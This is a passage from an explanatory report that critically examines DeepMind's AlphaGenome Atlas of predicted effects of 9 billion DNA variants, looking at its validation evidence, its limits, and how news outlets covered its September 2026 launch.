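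#### The DNM1 variant

Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, used AVI to re-examine several unsolved cases. One patient had epileptic encephalopathy, a severe epilepsy that also impairs brain function. The score drew attention to a variant in DNM1, a gene that nerve cells need to pass signals to each other. Doctors already knew that faults in this gene could cause the disease.

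Splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's score. AlphaGenome predicted that the new letter creates a false splice site in a version of the gene's RNA that occurs only in the brain. The cell would then keep 39 extra letters of RNA and add 13 amino acids to the protein. The prediction could explain why an earlier test was inconclusive. Kahn reports that researchers had sequenced RNA from the patient's blood, but blood cells make very little of this part of the RNA.

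To check the prediction, the researchers altered a stretch of 265 letters around the site and measured splicing for 796 variants in five cell lines. That is about the number of single-letter changes possible in a stretch of that length (265 × 3 = 795). The patient's variant had the predicted effect, and some nearby variants had similar ones. On this evidence, the researchers reclassified the patient's variant as likely pathogenic.

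This is the most complete example in the launch material because it connects a predicted molecular effect to a measured one, and then to a disease with a known link to the gene. Google's blog post fairly described the prediction as "crucial supporting evidence" for solving the case, because the diagnosis also needed the laboratory work and the earlier research on DNM1. But one success among several re-examined cases is not enough to estimate a success rate.

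In the same experiment, AlphaGenome's splicing score separated the variants that changed splicing from those that did not with an area under the curve of 0.943. SpliceAI, a 2019 program that predicts only splicing, reached 0.940, and a similar program called Pangolin reached 0.939, according to Switzerland Omics. The experiment supports AlphaGenome's splicing predictions in this stretch of DNA, but the differences are so small that a laboratory that ran SpliceAI on the right variant might have reached the same hypothesis. AVI's practical advantage is that it can put such a variant at the top of a list before anyone suspects splicing.

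### Rare variants and protein levels in 54,000 people

Gareth Hawkes, a research fellow at the University of Exeter, used the Atlas to study variation in the general population. He and his colleagues used whole-genome sequences and blood measurements from up to 54,189 UK Biobank volunteers to look for non-coding variants that affect the levels of 2,028 proteins in the blood. They included only variants with a frequency below 0.1%.

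Such rare variants are hard to study one at a time because only a few people may carry each one, so geneticists test them in groups. A "burden test" checks whether people who carry any variant in the group have a higher or lower protein level than everyone else. The test works well if most variants in the group shift the level in the same direction, and badly if most have no effect.

For example, a region in front of the gene PLA2G7 contained 526 rare variants, four of which were in the top 1% by AVI score. Carriers of these four had protein levels 1.73 standard deviations below average.

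Suppose that each of the 526 variants has five carriers and that only the four selected variants have any effect. The 2,630 carriers in the full group would then average just 0.013 standard deviations below normal, which is too little to detect because the margin of random error for a group that size is about 0.02. The 20 carriers of the four selected variants would average 1.73 standard deviations below normal, with a margin of error of about 0.22. That effect is nearly eight times the error, so it would be easy to detect.

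The real results, reported by Switzerland Omics, followed this pattern. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. For all 526 variants, the best p-value was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which was not low enough for a study that ran so many tests. An older score called JARVIS narrowed the region to 33 variants and lowered the p-value about 300-fold, to 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹. The four variants that AVI selected lowered it by another factor of about 200, to 1.7 × 10⁻¹³. Fortune reported the drop from 526 candidates to four but omitted the JARVIS step, which makes AVI's improvement look larger than it was.

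Across all the proteins, adding groups selected with the Atlas produced 22% more independent associations between rare non-coding variants and protein levels than an analysis without the Atlas. The researchers then excluded associations that known individual variants could explain. Of the 241 that remained, 177 (73%) came from groups selected with the Atlas.

Circularity is less of a concern here than with ClinVar. Protein levels played no part in AVI's training, and all the variants in the analysis were rare, so AVI could gain little by telling rare variants from common ones. The test is less direct than the DNM1 experiment, though. It shows that the selected groups contain more variants that matter, but not that any one of them acts through the process or in the cells AlphaGenome predicted. Switzerland Omics would like a larger study in which researchers choose unclassified variants in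 advance, record the predicted changes and then measure the actual ones.

The Atlas also covers only some of the ways a variant can alter a protein's level. For example, a variant may reduce the amount of a transcription factor, which then affects genes on other chromosomes. AlphaGenome cannot predict such indirect effects because it takes as input only the DNA around the variant. Kahn notes that the preprint lists these effects among its limitations, along with gaps in the training data.

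Hawkes also searched hundreds of millions of non-coding variants for links to body mass index. He kept only the top 1% by predicted impact and identified 19 regions of the genome. Google DeepMind appropriately presented them as places for further research, since body mass index depends on diet, behaviour and a very large number of genes, and linking a region to it falls well short of explaining it. University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* described these regions with similar care, although it described the score more loosely.

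### A catalogue of DNA motifs

The Atlas also contains a catalogue of more than 2,500 motifs, which are short sequences that recur throughout the genome. Many are places where transcription factors attach. DeepMind derived the motifs from the same 9 billion predictions. If changing any of eight neighbouring letters greatly alters the prediction, while changing the letters on either side does little, those eight probably form a meaningful unit. DeepMind catalogued the patterns that appear at thousands of places and mapped their locations.

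Julia Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert of the Stowers Institute for Medical Research in Kansas City used the catalogue to sort transcription factors by what they do. Some open the DNA without switching on the gene, and others do both. Some repressors leave the DNA open but keep the gene off. An experiment that measures only accessibility would not distinguish such a repressor from a protein that just opens the DNA, so it is useful to have predictions of several kinds of activity at the same site.

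The researchers checked some of the predictions with ChIP-nexus, an experiment that records precisely where a protein touches DNA. According to Switzerland Omics, they tested three transcription factors and found them attached at predicted sites, with some differences between cell types that matched the predictions. Three is a small sample for a catalogue of this size. Zeitlinger told Fortune that four decades of experiments had confirmed only a tiny share of the motifs that the model predicts. The catalogue is therefore a valuable source of new hypotheses, but most of its entries have no experimental confirmation. Moran's objection to AlphaGenome applies to the confirmed sites too, since a protein can attach to DNA without affecting the body.

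### Who praised the Atlas at the launch

Most of the scientists whom DeepMind quoted or named in its launch material had worked on the project. Hawkes said in a statement supplied by DeepMind that researchers could use the Atlas "to shrink the haystack". Zeitlinger said that mapping thousands of sites without it "would not have been possible". Google DeepMind credits both as contributors, along with Covill, O'Donnell-Luria and Weilert. Their praise comes from experience with the database that few others had at that point, but they also had an interest in its success.

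The same list includes Caleb Lareau, who had called AlphaGenome a milestone in DeepMind's announcement of June 2025. DeepMind also thanked Marc Mansour and Anshul Kundaje, two other scientists who had praised the model, for technical support and feedback. These connections don't make their earlier opinions insincere, but they do mean that several of the warmest comments on AlphaGenome and the Atlas came from a fairly small circle.

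The University of Exeter announced that its academics were among the first to test the Atlas. A week earlier, it had hosted a workshop on genome interpretation, with DeepMind as a partner, that included training in AlphaGenome. The university's news release repeated the 22% result and included no outside opinion.

Ewan Birney, director of the European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge, is not among the credited contributors. According to Kahn, Birney said the institute was working to add AVI scores to its Variant Effect Predictor, a program that many laboratories already use to annotate variants. Birney also said such tools reach their full value when they are open and connected to other data. His institute's plan is a stronger endorsement than praise alone, because it would bring the scores to researchers who never visit DeepMind's website. However, it is not an independent test of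 accuracy, and the Variant Effect Predictor already supplies three of AVI's inputs.

Avsec was more reserved than some of the collaborators. He told reporters that the predictions were less accurate overall than AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure. He considered them good enough to guide further studies, but said researchers should not treat them as "the universal truth".

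## How Nature's news service reported the Atlas

In Nature's news report on the Atlas, a scientist outside the project also made Avsec's comparison with AlphaFold. The report appeared on launch day under the headline *DeepMind's new genome 'atlas' charts effects of all 9 billion human gene mutations*. A day later, the newspaper China Science Daily ran a closely matching report in Chinese by Wen Lele, *DeepMind全新基因组“图谱”绘制90亿个人类基因突变的影响* (文, 2026). It gives the developers' and experts' views but does not credit Nature.

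### What the report led with and whom it quoted

Nature's news story opens by describing how easy it is to get lost in the human genome, and presents the Atlas as a map. Researchers hope it will help them diagnose rare, unexplained diseases, find the biology behind common ones and work out how DNA sequences control genes.

Nature's headline was less precise than this. "Charts effects" could suggest that the effects were measured, though the Chinese version's subheading makes clear that they are predictions. "All" is accurate only for single-letter changes. Most of the 9 billion changes are outside the protein-coding parts of genes.

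In the story, Dhavi Hariharan, a product manager at DeepMind, said that users of AlphaGenome's programming interface kept asking for one simple score they could use to decide whether a variant deserved a closer look. Their requests led to the AVI score. Avsec, who also works at DeepMind, was most excited about the motifs, which he hoped would give scientists a searchable dictionary of non-coding DNA.

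The article also reports the preprint's finding that the AVI score alone can reliably separate pathogenic variants from harmless ones in a clinical database. "Reliably" somewhat overstates the result, since AVI performed weakly on variants at the start of the RNA.

Gareth Hawkes described his work on UK Biobank. The article introduces him as a statistical geneticist at Exeter and doesn't mention his part in the project, so readers could take him for an outsider.

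Google DeepMind does not list the other four, Mafalda Dias, Jonathan Frazer, Ben Lehner and Martin Kircher, as contributors or thank them. Its announcement had relied on collaborators, so these four gave readers outside views that the launch material lacked. However, the two most cautious, Lehner and Kircher, appear at the very end of the Chinese version, after the epilepsy case, the motifs and the UK Biobank results.

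### A computing barrier for rare-disease researchers

Dias and Frazer, computational biologists at the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona, helped develop EVE, a program that uses evolutionary data to predict which protein changes cause disease. The article reports their view that rare-disease researchers usually rely on models that need less computing, because few groups can run a model like AlphaGenome across a whole genome. They expected the Atlas to be valuable because it removes this barrier.

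One person's genome differs from the reference at about 4 to 5 million places. At one second per variant, a single high-end chip would need about 52 days to score 4.5 million variants. A laboratory that discarded common variants and kept 100,000 rare ones would still need about 28 hours per patient. Looking up the stored scores takes far less computing, and a laboratory can do it for every patient it has sequenced.

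Dias and Frazer were thinking of people who already write code but could not afford to run the model on millions of variants.

Removing either obstacle makes AlphaGenome's predictions easier to get but no more accurate, because the Atlas stores the same predictions that the model would calculate on demand. A laboratory that switches from a simpler program to the Atlas therefore gains only if AlphaGenome's predictions are better for the variants it studies.

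### What a score leaves out in diagnosis

Kircher, a bioinformatician at the Max Delbrück Center in Berlin, helped create CADD, the older ranking tool that DeepMind used as a comparison, but he welcomed the Atlas as a practical and generous way to let more people use a powerful model. According to the article, he also said it could not replace experiments or attention to the details of each case when diagnosing disease.

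The DNM1 variant illustrates his point about experiments, because researchers reclassified it only after measuring its effect on splicing in cells. His point about individual cases follows from the fact that the Atlas has one entry per variant, which is the same for everyone who carries it.

A sick child and the child's healthy mother may both have a high-scoring variant. The variant's score is the same whether the suspected disease requires one faulty copy of the gene or two. If the disease is severe and one faulty copy is enough to cause it, the mother's good health counts against the variant but does not rule it out, since some people with a disease-causing variant never become ill. If the disease requires two faulty copies, a doctor would expect a mother with one to be healthy, and would next look for a second faulty copy inherited from the father.

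### Lehner and the AlphaFold comparison

Lehner expected the Atlas to be very useful but did not consider it revolutionary. According to the Chinese version, he said that this was not an AlphaFold moment, that genomic models such as AlphaGenome were still far from excellent at prediction, and that nobody should yet base clinical decisions on them alone. He wanted the field to focus on producing experimental data, which could eventually make these models as good as AlphaFold. The Chinese version does not mention the DeepMind funding he had declared in January, though his criticism shows little sign of being influenced by it.

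Lehner's own data give some idea of what "far from excellent" means. He is one of the researchers behind OpenSplice, a collection of experiments that measured how mutations change splicing. Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026), in *BEND 2.0*, used 590,104 of these mutations, spread over 466 genes, to compare several models. They calculated the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects within each gene, then averaged across genes:

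| Source of the ranking | Average correlation with the measurements |
|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | 0.621 |
| SpliceAI | 0.674 |
| Repeat measurements of the same mutations | 0.809 |

AlphaGenome's ranking is good enough to help a laboratory choose what to test, but it is much less accurate than repeating the experiment. It also does worse than SpliceAI, which predicts only splicing. The test sequences were much shorter than the million letters AlphaGenome can take, so its ability to use distant DNA could not help.

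#### Why protein structures were easier to check

Scientists adopted AlphaFold quickly because it worked so well. "Everyone's using AlphaFold," the geneticist Alex Palazzo of the University of Toronto told The New York Times (Zimmer, 2026). Much of that success depended on conditions that existed before DeepMind began.

Structure prediction had an unusually clear goal. Many proteins fold into one main shape, and laboratories can determine the atoms' positions using X-rays or electron microscopes. Researchers have collected these structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971.

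Protein structure predictions also had a fair test in a contest called CASP. Every two years since 1994, its organizers have given entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have solved, or are about to solve, but have not yet released. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100, which measures how closely the predicted positions match the experimental ones. The organizers regard a score of around 90 as comparable in accuracy to an experimental result.

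Related proteins in different species usually keep a similar shape even as their sequences change through evolution. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so a program can compare thousands of related sequences to infer which parts of the protein lie close together.

Google DeepMind says the 2022 expansion of its AlphaFold database brought it to more than 200 million predicted protein structures, compared with around 190,000 experimental ones, or more than 1,000 predictions for each measured structure. Researchers had good reason to trust many of these predictions because AlphaFold had passed blind tests and gives a confidence estimate for each part of a structure.

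#### The data that gene regulation lacks

A DNA change can have different effects in different tissues, so there is no single correct answer to predict, as there is with a protein's shape. The same change may raise a gene's activity in the liver, lower it in the developing brain and do nothing in blood, and someone would have to measure each effect separately.

Biologists have a great deal of data on gene regulation. The Broad Institute's *How massive datasets generated at Broad are powering the latest AI models* describes resources that its scientists had helped build for more than a decade, including GTEx and ENCODE. But most of this data is the wrong kind for learning what a mutation does. AlphaFold was trained on the measured structures of many thousands of different proteins. AlphaGenome was trained on thousands of kinds of measurement, but for human DNA nearly all of them were paired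 with the same reference sequence.

Evolutionary comparisons are also less helpful here. Many enhancers keep their function even as their sequences change, so there is often no large family of related sequences to compare.

Genetics also has blind tests, including the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, which Yana Bromberg had recommended for AlphaMissense. A good result in such a test applies mainly to the kind of effect and the cells that the experimenters measured. A model that predicts splicing well in one cell line may still predict poorly what an enhancer does in neurons.

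OpenSplice is an example of the data Lehner wants. Users of the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *OpenSplice ExonExplorer* can choose an exon and see the effect of each mutation on a heat map. It resembles a small version of the Atlas, with measurements instead of predictions. OpenSplice covers only splicing, and the Atlas has about 15,000 single-letter variants for every OpenSplice mutation in the benchmark.

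Enhancers would require similar work in many kinds of cell. Testing all 3,000 possible single-letter changes to a 1,000-letter enhancer in 100 cell types would take 300,000 measurements. Such data would show whether the model correctly predicts the direction, size and tissue of each effect, which Switzerland Omics considers a harder test than checking whether high-scoring variants tend to matter.

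However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGenome. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's overall shape, and DeepMind did not validate it for predicting how a single mutation changes that shape. The Atlas deals entirely with single changes, which are a harder problem. Lehner's point still holds as a warning about accuracy, because AlphaFold's record is no evidence that the Atlas is equally dependable, even though DeepMind made both and modelled the Atlas on the AlphaFold database.

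### One change at a time

The story's other main caveat came from Avsec himself, who stressed that the Atlas applies one mutation at a time to the reference genome, so it cannot directly capture the combined effect of several. For some pairs of variants, the combined effect is very different from the sum of their separate effects.

Splicing provides a good example because Lehner and others have worked out how such effects combine. Baeza-Centurion, Miñana and colleagues, in *Mutations primarily alter the inclusion of alternatively spliced exons*, give a formula for the effect of a mutation on how often cells include an exon in the finished RNA. It can be written as:

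new percentage = 100 × A × P ÷ (100 − P + A × P)

Before the mutation, P percent of RNA copies include the exon. The mutation multiplies the odds of inclusion by A. If A is 1, the mutation has no effect, and if A is below 1, cells leave the exon out more often.

If cells include an exon in 96% of RNA copies and a hypothetical variant cuts the odds of inclusion to a sixth (A = 1/6), the formula gives 100 × 16 ÷ (4 + 16) = 80% inclusion. If a second hypothetical variant has the same effect and acts independently, the effects on the odds multiply, so A for the pair is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36.

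| DNA sequence | Odds of including the exon | RNA copies with the exon | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 24 to 1 | 96% | 0 |
| First variant only | 4 to 1 | 80% | −16 |
| Second variant only | 4 to 1 | 80% | −16 |
| Both, if the two changes simply added up | 16 to 9 | 64% | −32 |
| Both, from the formula | 2 to 3 | 40% | −56 |

If the two separate effects added up, the exon would appear in 64% of RNA copies, but the formula gives 40%. Bjerregaard and colleagues define an interaction as the combined effect minus the sum of the separate effects, which here is −56 − (−32) = −24 percentage points.

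This happens because an exon included in nearly 100% of RNA copies can lose some strength with little effect on inclusion. The first variant uses up much of that margin, so the second lowers inclusion more. When inclusion starts low, adding the two drops overstates their combined effect instead. If cells include an exon in only 40% of RNA copies, each of these variants alone would reduce this to 10%. Adding the two drops would give −20%, which is impossible, while the formula gives about 2%.

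Experiments support the general pattern. Baeza-Centurion and colleagues reconstructed an ancestral version of an exon in the gene FAS and made every possible single-letter change in it. Cells included the ancestral exon about 96% of the time, and 91% of the changes shifted inclusion by less than 10 percentage points. Mutations had much stronger effects in the modern human version, which cells include about half the time. Using data from another gene, the researchers estimated that 42.4% of mutations in an exon would shift its inclusion by at least 10 points if it started at 50%, but only 3.6% would if it started at 99%.

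A variant with a small predicted effect in the Atlas could therefore have a large effect in a person whose other variants have weakened the same exon. A researcher who kept only high-scoring variants might discard two variants that are harmful together.

#### Can researchers combine entries from the Atlas?

Some scores are easier to combine than others. Expression scores are logarithms, so adding two of them multiplies the changes in expression, which is reasonable if the variants act independently. Splicing scores give the size of a change in probability but not its direction, so adding them could make a second variant appear to worsen the effect of the first when it actually repairs it. Adding AVI scores makes no sense because they are ranks, and two variants that are each in the top 1% do not make a pair in the top 0.01%.

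In coding DNA, one change can cancel the worst effect of another nearby. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three letters. CAG stands for the amino acid glutamine, and changing the C to a T gives TAG, a signal to stop making the protein. Changing the G to a T instead gives CAT, which stands for histidine. If both changes are on the same copy of the chromosome, the group becomes TAT, which stands for tyrosine, and the cell keeps making the protein. The Atlas entry for the C-to-T change would still describe a protein cut short.

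Avsec said that statistical methods could try to account for combined effects, though the article does not name the methods. The burden tests that Hawkes used don't measure how two variants act together in one person.

Storing every pair of changes in advance would be impractical. Pairs within 100 letters of each other would alone number about 2.7 trillion, 300 times as many entries as the Atlas has now. A researcher interested in one pair can instead run AlphaGenome on a sequence that contains both changes.

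Bjerregaard and colleagues tested how well this works using data from experiments on short regulatory sequences. Each sequence came in two versions that differed by one letter, and the experimenters had made the same mutations in both. Across 68,026 such comparisons, AlphaGenome's predictions of how the one-letter difference altered a mutation's effect correlated with the measurements at 0.260. It did best when the mutation was within 10 positions of that letter.

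However, ignoring the background letter made little difference to the overall results. When the researchers replaced AlphaGenome's two predictions for each mutation with their average, the correlation with the measured effects fell only from 0.528 to 0.521, so one-at-a-time predictions are nearly as good for ranking mutations in these sequences. But an average result across thousands of mutations is a poor guide to an unusual pair in one patient, and short sequences cannot show how a variant in a gene combines with one in a distant enhancer.

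Interactions are also hard to measure. Calculating one requires measuring three effects, one for each variant and one for the pair, and the errors in all three accumulate. In a set of splicing experiments that included 48,054 double mutations, repeat measurements of the interactions had a correlation of only 0.171. Better predictions for pairs of variants will need more experiments and more precise ones.

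## How other outlets reported the launch

Nature's news story drew on four scientists from outside the project. Other outlets that covered the launch between 8 and 10 September 2026 used fewer outside sources or none, and several mostly retold DeepMind's announcement. Scientific American and Fortune did the most reporting of their own.

### Scientific American

Scientific American published Mary Randolph and Peter Hall's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* on launch day. The hopeful headline is about understanding disease, not treating it. The reporters quoted Kohli and Avsec of DeepMind, as well as Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, whom DeepMind does not list among its collaborators.

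Sebat expected the Atlas to streamline his laboratory's work "because we don't actually have to compute anything". How much time this saves depends on the study. Psychiatric geneticists often look for new mutations, which a child has but neither parent does. A child typically has 60 or 70 new single-letter changes, so a study of 1,000 children might involve about 65,000. At one second per variant, AlphaGenome could score these in about 18 hours on one high-end chip. Looking up the scores in the Atlas is easier, but a laboratory with the right chip and some programming skill could already manage the computation. The same chip would need more than nine years to score 300 million variants, the scale of Hawkes's search for links to body mass index.

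"We literally can just look up everything," Sebat added. That is true of single-letter changes, but the Atlas includes a short insertion or deletion only if DeepMind found it in its population databases. It also leaves out deletions and duplications of many thousands of letters, some of which greatly raise the risk of autism or schizophrenia. Sebat's comments were about convenience, and the article includes no outside opinion on how often the predictions are right.

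Avsec described the Atlas as a starting point. He recommended beginning with the AVI score when a researcher does not know which cell types or molecular processes a disease involves. The AVI score does not distinguish between tissues, so by the same reasoning, a researcher who already knows that a disease damages the retina, for example, may do better to begin with predictions for the most relevant tissue.

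He also suggested that the Atlas may be especially useful for questions involving more than one variant. This seems to conflict with his warning to Nature that the Atlas changes one letter at a time, unless he meant studies that compare many variants, each with its own score. The Atlas makes those studies much easier, but it does not predict what several variants do together in one person.

#### "Far less accurate" than AlphaFold's database

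Randolph and Hall wrote that the Atlas is 30 times larger than AlphaFold's database, "although it is far less accurate". They gave no figure or source for the claim about accuracy. In Fortune, Kahn cited Avsec for a milder claim, that the predictions were not as accurate overall as AlphaFold's.

The two systems have no common scale, so "far" is a judgement, though Lehner's comments to Nature support it. The sentence was still useful to readers because most other reports gave the Atlas's size without such a warning.

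TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized an article about the launch, pointed out that the factor of 30 in the size comparison refers to the volume of data, not the number of entries. By number of entries, the Atlas is about 45 times larger, with 9 billion variants against 200 million protein structures. Neither figure is a good guide to usefulness, because each Atlas entry describes a single changed letter of DNA, while each structure describes a whole protein.

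#### Does the Atlas cover coding DNA?

Scientific American made one clear mistake. After explaining that AlphaMissense makes predictions for coding DNA, it wrote that the new atlas "covers everything else". The atlas also covers coding DNA. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that the AVI score works for both coding and non-coding DNA, and the total of 9 billion includes both. Without the coding 2%, the total would be about 8.8 billion.

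The Atlas has an entry for the mutation that causes sickle cell anaemia, because that mutation replaces a single letter. A reader of the article could conclude otherwise, since the reporters gave the disease as an example of one caused by a variant in coding DNA. The confusion is understandable, as Avsec told Fortune that AlphaMissense "looks at proteins" and that AlphaGenome focuses on the regulatory part of the genome. He was describing the separate models, which the Atlas combines in its AVI score.

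### Fortune and Kohli's briefing

Fortune's headline was the most precise of the launch week. It described the Atlas as "AI-powered predictions" for the effect of all possible "single-point mutations", making clear that the effects are predicted and what kind of mutation the database covers.

Kahn also gave the fullest account of Kohli's briefing. Kohli said the Atlas was helping to complete the Human Genome Project, the international effort that published its sequence of human DNA in 2003. He compared the sequence to a book that scientists had acquired without knowing how to read it. Kahn wrote that the project had mapped the entire sequence, but researchers did not close the remaining gaps until 2022. Kohli's comparison makes the Atlas sound more settled than it is, because its reading of each letter is a prediction and laboratories have checked very few of these predictions.

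Kahn reported more limitations than Scientific American did, including the model's weakness with enhancers and the gaps in its training data. All of them came from Avsec or the preprint. Kahn quoted three scientists from outside the company: Hawkes and Zeitlinger, who had worked on the project, and Birney, who had not. Kahn did not mention that Birney's European Bioinformatics Institute runs the AlphaFold database with DeepMind. Nobody in the article gave an independent view of the Atlas's accuracy.

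Kahn overstated the evidence when he wrote that the non-coding 98% of the genome "governs when and where genes are switched on". Biologists have shown this for some non-coding DNA, but they disagree about how much of the rest has any function. His claim closely follows Google DeepMind's announcement, which described the same 98% as orchestrating gene activity.

### Reports that retold other accounts

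SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes* (2026) appeared nearly ten hours after Fortune's article and closely resembles it, but does not credit Fortune. Both articles describe the Atlas as a precomputed catalogue of each substitution's likely effect on the "machinery that switches genes on and off". Both contrast it with work that would have taken human lifetimes, and they use the same quotations from Hawkes, Zeitlinger and Avsec. The SiliconANGLE reporter seems to have worked from Fortune's text, because so many sentences match, though some of the shared material could have come from DeepMind's press material.

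Kahn had written that DeepMind was releasing its paper on bioRxiv, a website for preprints. SiliconANGLE reported that the paper was published in Nature, which would mean that other scientists had reviewed it first. Nature had published the paper on the AlphaGenome model in January, and the reporter probably confused the two papers.

SiliconANGLE also changed the advice on medical use. According to Kahn, the preprint described the Atlas as a research tool that could form only part of the evidence behind a diagnosis. SiliconANGLE wrote that it "should only be used to form part of a clinical diagnosis". Kahn's wording limits how much a diagnosis can rely on a prediction. A doctor could read SiliconANGLE's wording as permission to use the Atlas in diagnosis, although Google DeepMind stated that AlphaGenome was not validated or approved for any clinical use.

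On the technology news site The Next Web, *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (Constantin, 2026) took its account of the research from the announcement. The article correctly included both coding and non-coding DNA, but it merged two separate studies when it described a London model, run on British data by a British researcher, as producing "a result an American institute then checked in the lab".

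The laboratory experiments tested the DNM1 variant from the Broad Institute's epilepsy case and were unrelated to Hawkes's study. Readers of The Next Web could easily have believed that the experiments had confirmed Hawkes's 22% increase in associations.

The Spanish technology site Hipertextual also relied on the announcement. Its headline, *Google lanza AlphaGenome Atlas, una IA que ayuda a detectar enfermedades raras* (Miranda, 2026), called the Atlas "an AI that helps detect rare diseases". The Atlas is a database and does not detect disease. In the case Miranda described, doctors already knew the patient had a severe epilepsy, and the AVI score helped researchers find a likely cause. The subheading more accurately described a tool that predicts the effect of 9 billion variants.

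Tech Brew's *Google mapped every possible typo in your DNA*, published on 9 September, was short and informal but more cautious than either. It quoted Carl de Boer, a genomicist at the University of British Columbia, who warned that the AVI score could be "easily misinterpreted", but it did not give the source of the quote. Its other warnings came from unnamed experts, who said that the Atlas would not replace experiments and should not drive clinical decisions on its own. Kircher and Lehner had given Nature the same warnings the day before.

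De Boer's warning proved justified on 10 September, when Hawkes's university, the University of Exeter, published a news release that presented the score as a likelihood of disease. The news reports were more careful. Kahn correctly explained the score as a rank, and SiliconANGLE described it as a way to choose which variants to investigate.

The reports also differed in whom they quoted and which weaknesses they mentioned:

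| Report | People quoted | Scientists outside the project | Limits mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Kohli, Avsec, Sebat | Sebat, on saving time | Less accurate than AlphaFold's database; single-letter changes give only part of the picture of genetic disease |
| Fortune (Kahn) | Kohli, Avsec, Hawkes, Zeitlinger, Birney | Birney, on connecting the score to other tools | Misses some variants, especially in enhancers; gaps in training data; weak on indirect effects; no substitute for experiments |
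| SiliconANGLE | Avsec, Hawkes, Zeitlinger | None | Much the same as Fortune |
| Hipertextual (Miranda) | Nobody | None | None on accuracy |
| Tech Brew | De Boer | De Boer, on misreading the score | Less accurate than AlphaFold; misses some changes in enhancers; no basis for clinical decisions on its own |

None of the outside scientists named in the table commented on how well the predictions match experiments. During the launch week, the only independent opinion on this was Lehner's, in Nature.

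### Free for academics, licensed for companies

Google DeepMind made the Atlas free for non-commercial use from the first day and promised commercial access through Google Cloud "soon". Its shorter post on Google's blog omitted this distinction and described the website as opening access to clinical researchers and biologists "worldwide", which could lead a biologist at a drug company to think the Atlas was free for them too.

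Scientific American reported that drugmakers and other commercial users would need a licence, whereas companies can use the AlphaFold database without paying. It added that AlphaFold's free release was "reportedly" behind recent upheaval at DeepMind, including the move of its former chief, Demis Hassabis, to the parent company, Alphabet. The article did not identify those reports, so it is weak evidence for that explanation.

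According to Kahn, Kohli said that DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, would have access to the Atlas but would also need a commercial licence. Kohli did not give the terms, and Constantin noted that DeepMind had published no prices. It was therefore unclear in September whether a small biotech company could easily afford a licence.

According to Google DeepMind, companies could already use the AlphaGenome model commercially through Google Cloud. A company interested in a few hundred variants could run the model on them without waiting for the Atlas. Ranking every variant in thousands of genomes this way would be much more expensive, so the delay mattered most for large studies.

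The licence could also complicate Birney's plan to add AVI scores to the Variant Effect Predictor, which both companies and universities use. Birney told Fortune that such tools reach their full value when they are open. If the scores carry a non-commercial restriction, the institute may have to withhold them from some users or arrange separate terms. The launch-week reports did not discuss this.

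Constantin was the only one of these reporters to discuss European law. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The article's subheading describes the division between academic and commercial users as "exactly the boundary" on which that exemption depends. The two match only roughly, because the exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on whether the user is a university or a business. A drug company can do scientific research, for example, and a university hospital can use software to treat patients.

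### Common wordings and what DeepMind had written

Many of the week's imprecise phrases came from Google DeepMind itself. Its announcement and its shorter post both call the Atlas the most comprehensive catalogue of how genetic mutations "affect molecular biology". The effects are predictions, as the announcement's title and opening sentence make clear, but the phrase suggests that they were observed. Miranda translated it almost word for word. The University of Exeter's wording was more accurate, calling the Atlas the most comprehensive catalogue "to predict" how genetic changes affect molecular biology.

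DeepMind wrote of "genetic mutations", meaning changes anywhere in the DNA. Nature's headline changed this to "gene mutations", which many readers will take to mean changes in the instructions for proteins. Only about 2% of the 9 billion changes are in those instructions. A larger share are inside genes, which also include introns, but many are between genes. "Mutation" can also suggest a change that someone already has, but large sequencing projects have not found most of these changes in anyone.

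Constantin and Tech Brew both used "typo" in headlines, but the word did not come from DeepMind. It is easy to understand, but it implies that the reference genome is correct and that every difference from it is a mistake. At some positions the reference has the rarer letter, so most people have the supposed typo.

Tech Brew also told readers that the Atlas predicts how each change "could affect you". It predicts effects on molecular activity in cells, starting from a standard sequence rather than the reader's own genome. The subheading makes a different error, stating that the database can "predict every possible single-letter change". AlphaGenome predicts the effects of those changes, which a program can list without any prediction by writing down the three alternatives at each position.

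Tech Brew named sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis as diseases that a single-letter change can cause. This is correct, but the most common cystic fibrosis mutation deletes three letters, so someone looking for it would need the Atlas's separate set of insertions and deletions, not its 9 billion single-letter changes.

Scientific American and Kahn attributed to Kohli the claim that any researcher could now reach a comprehensive map of human genetic variation in a browser for the first time. Tech Brew made a similar claim without attributing it to anyone. It wrote that researchers could "for the first time" look up any single-letter change for free and get a quick idea of whether it matters, although they had been able to do that with CADD for years.

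None of these reports claimed that DeepMind had "cracked" the genome, though Kohli's remark about learning to read the book came closest. Some did raise the prospect of medical benefits well beyond what the evidence showed. The news aggregator AInauten ran the headline *Google's Atlas of the human genome could pave the way for new treatments*, and its summary attributed that hope to DeepMind's scientists. In its own comment, the aggregator cautioned that years of validation, clinical trials and regulatory work lie between a predictive map and an approved therapy.

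## Live Science's report of 23 September and how to treat a prediction

Live Science published RJ Mackenzie's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research* on 23 September 2026, 15 days after the Atlas came out. The headline continues with a warning from experts "to take its predictions with caution", and the subheading adds that the predictions "aren't always accurate". No launch-week headline had included a warning.

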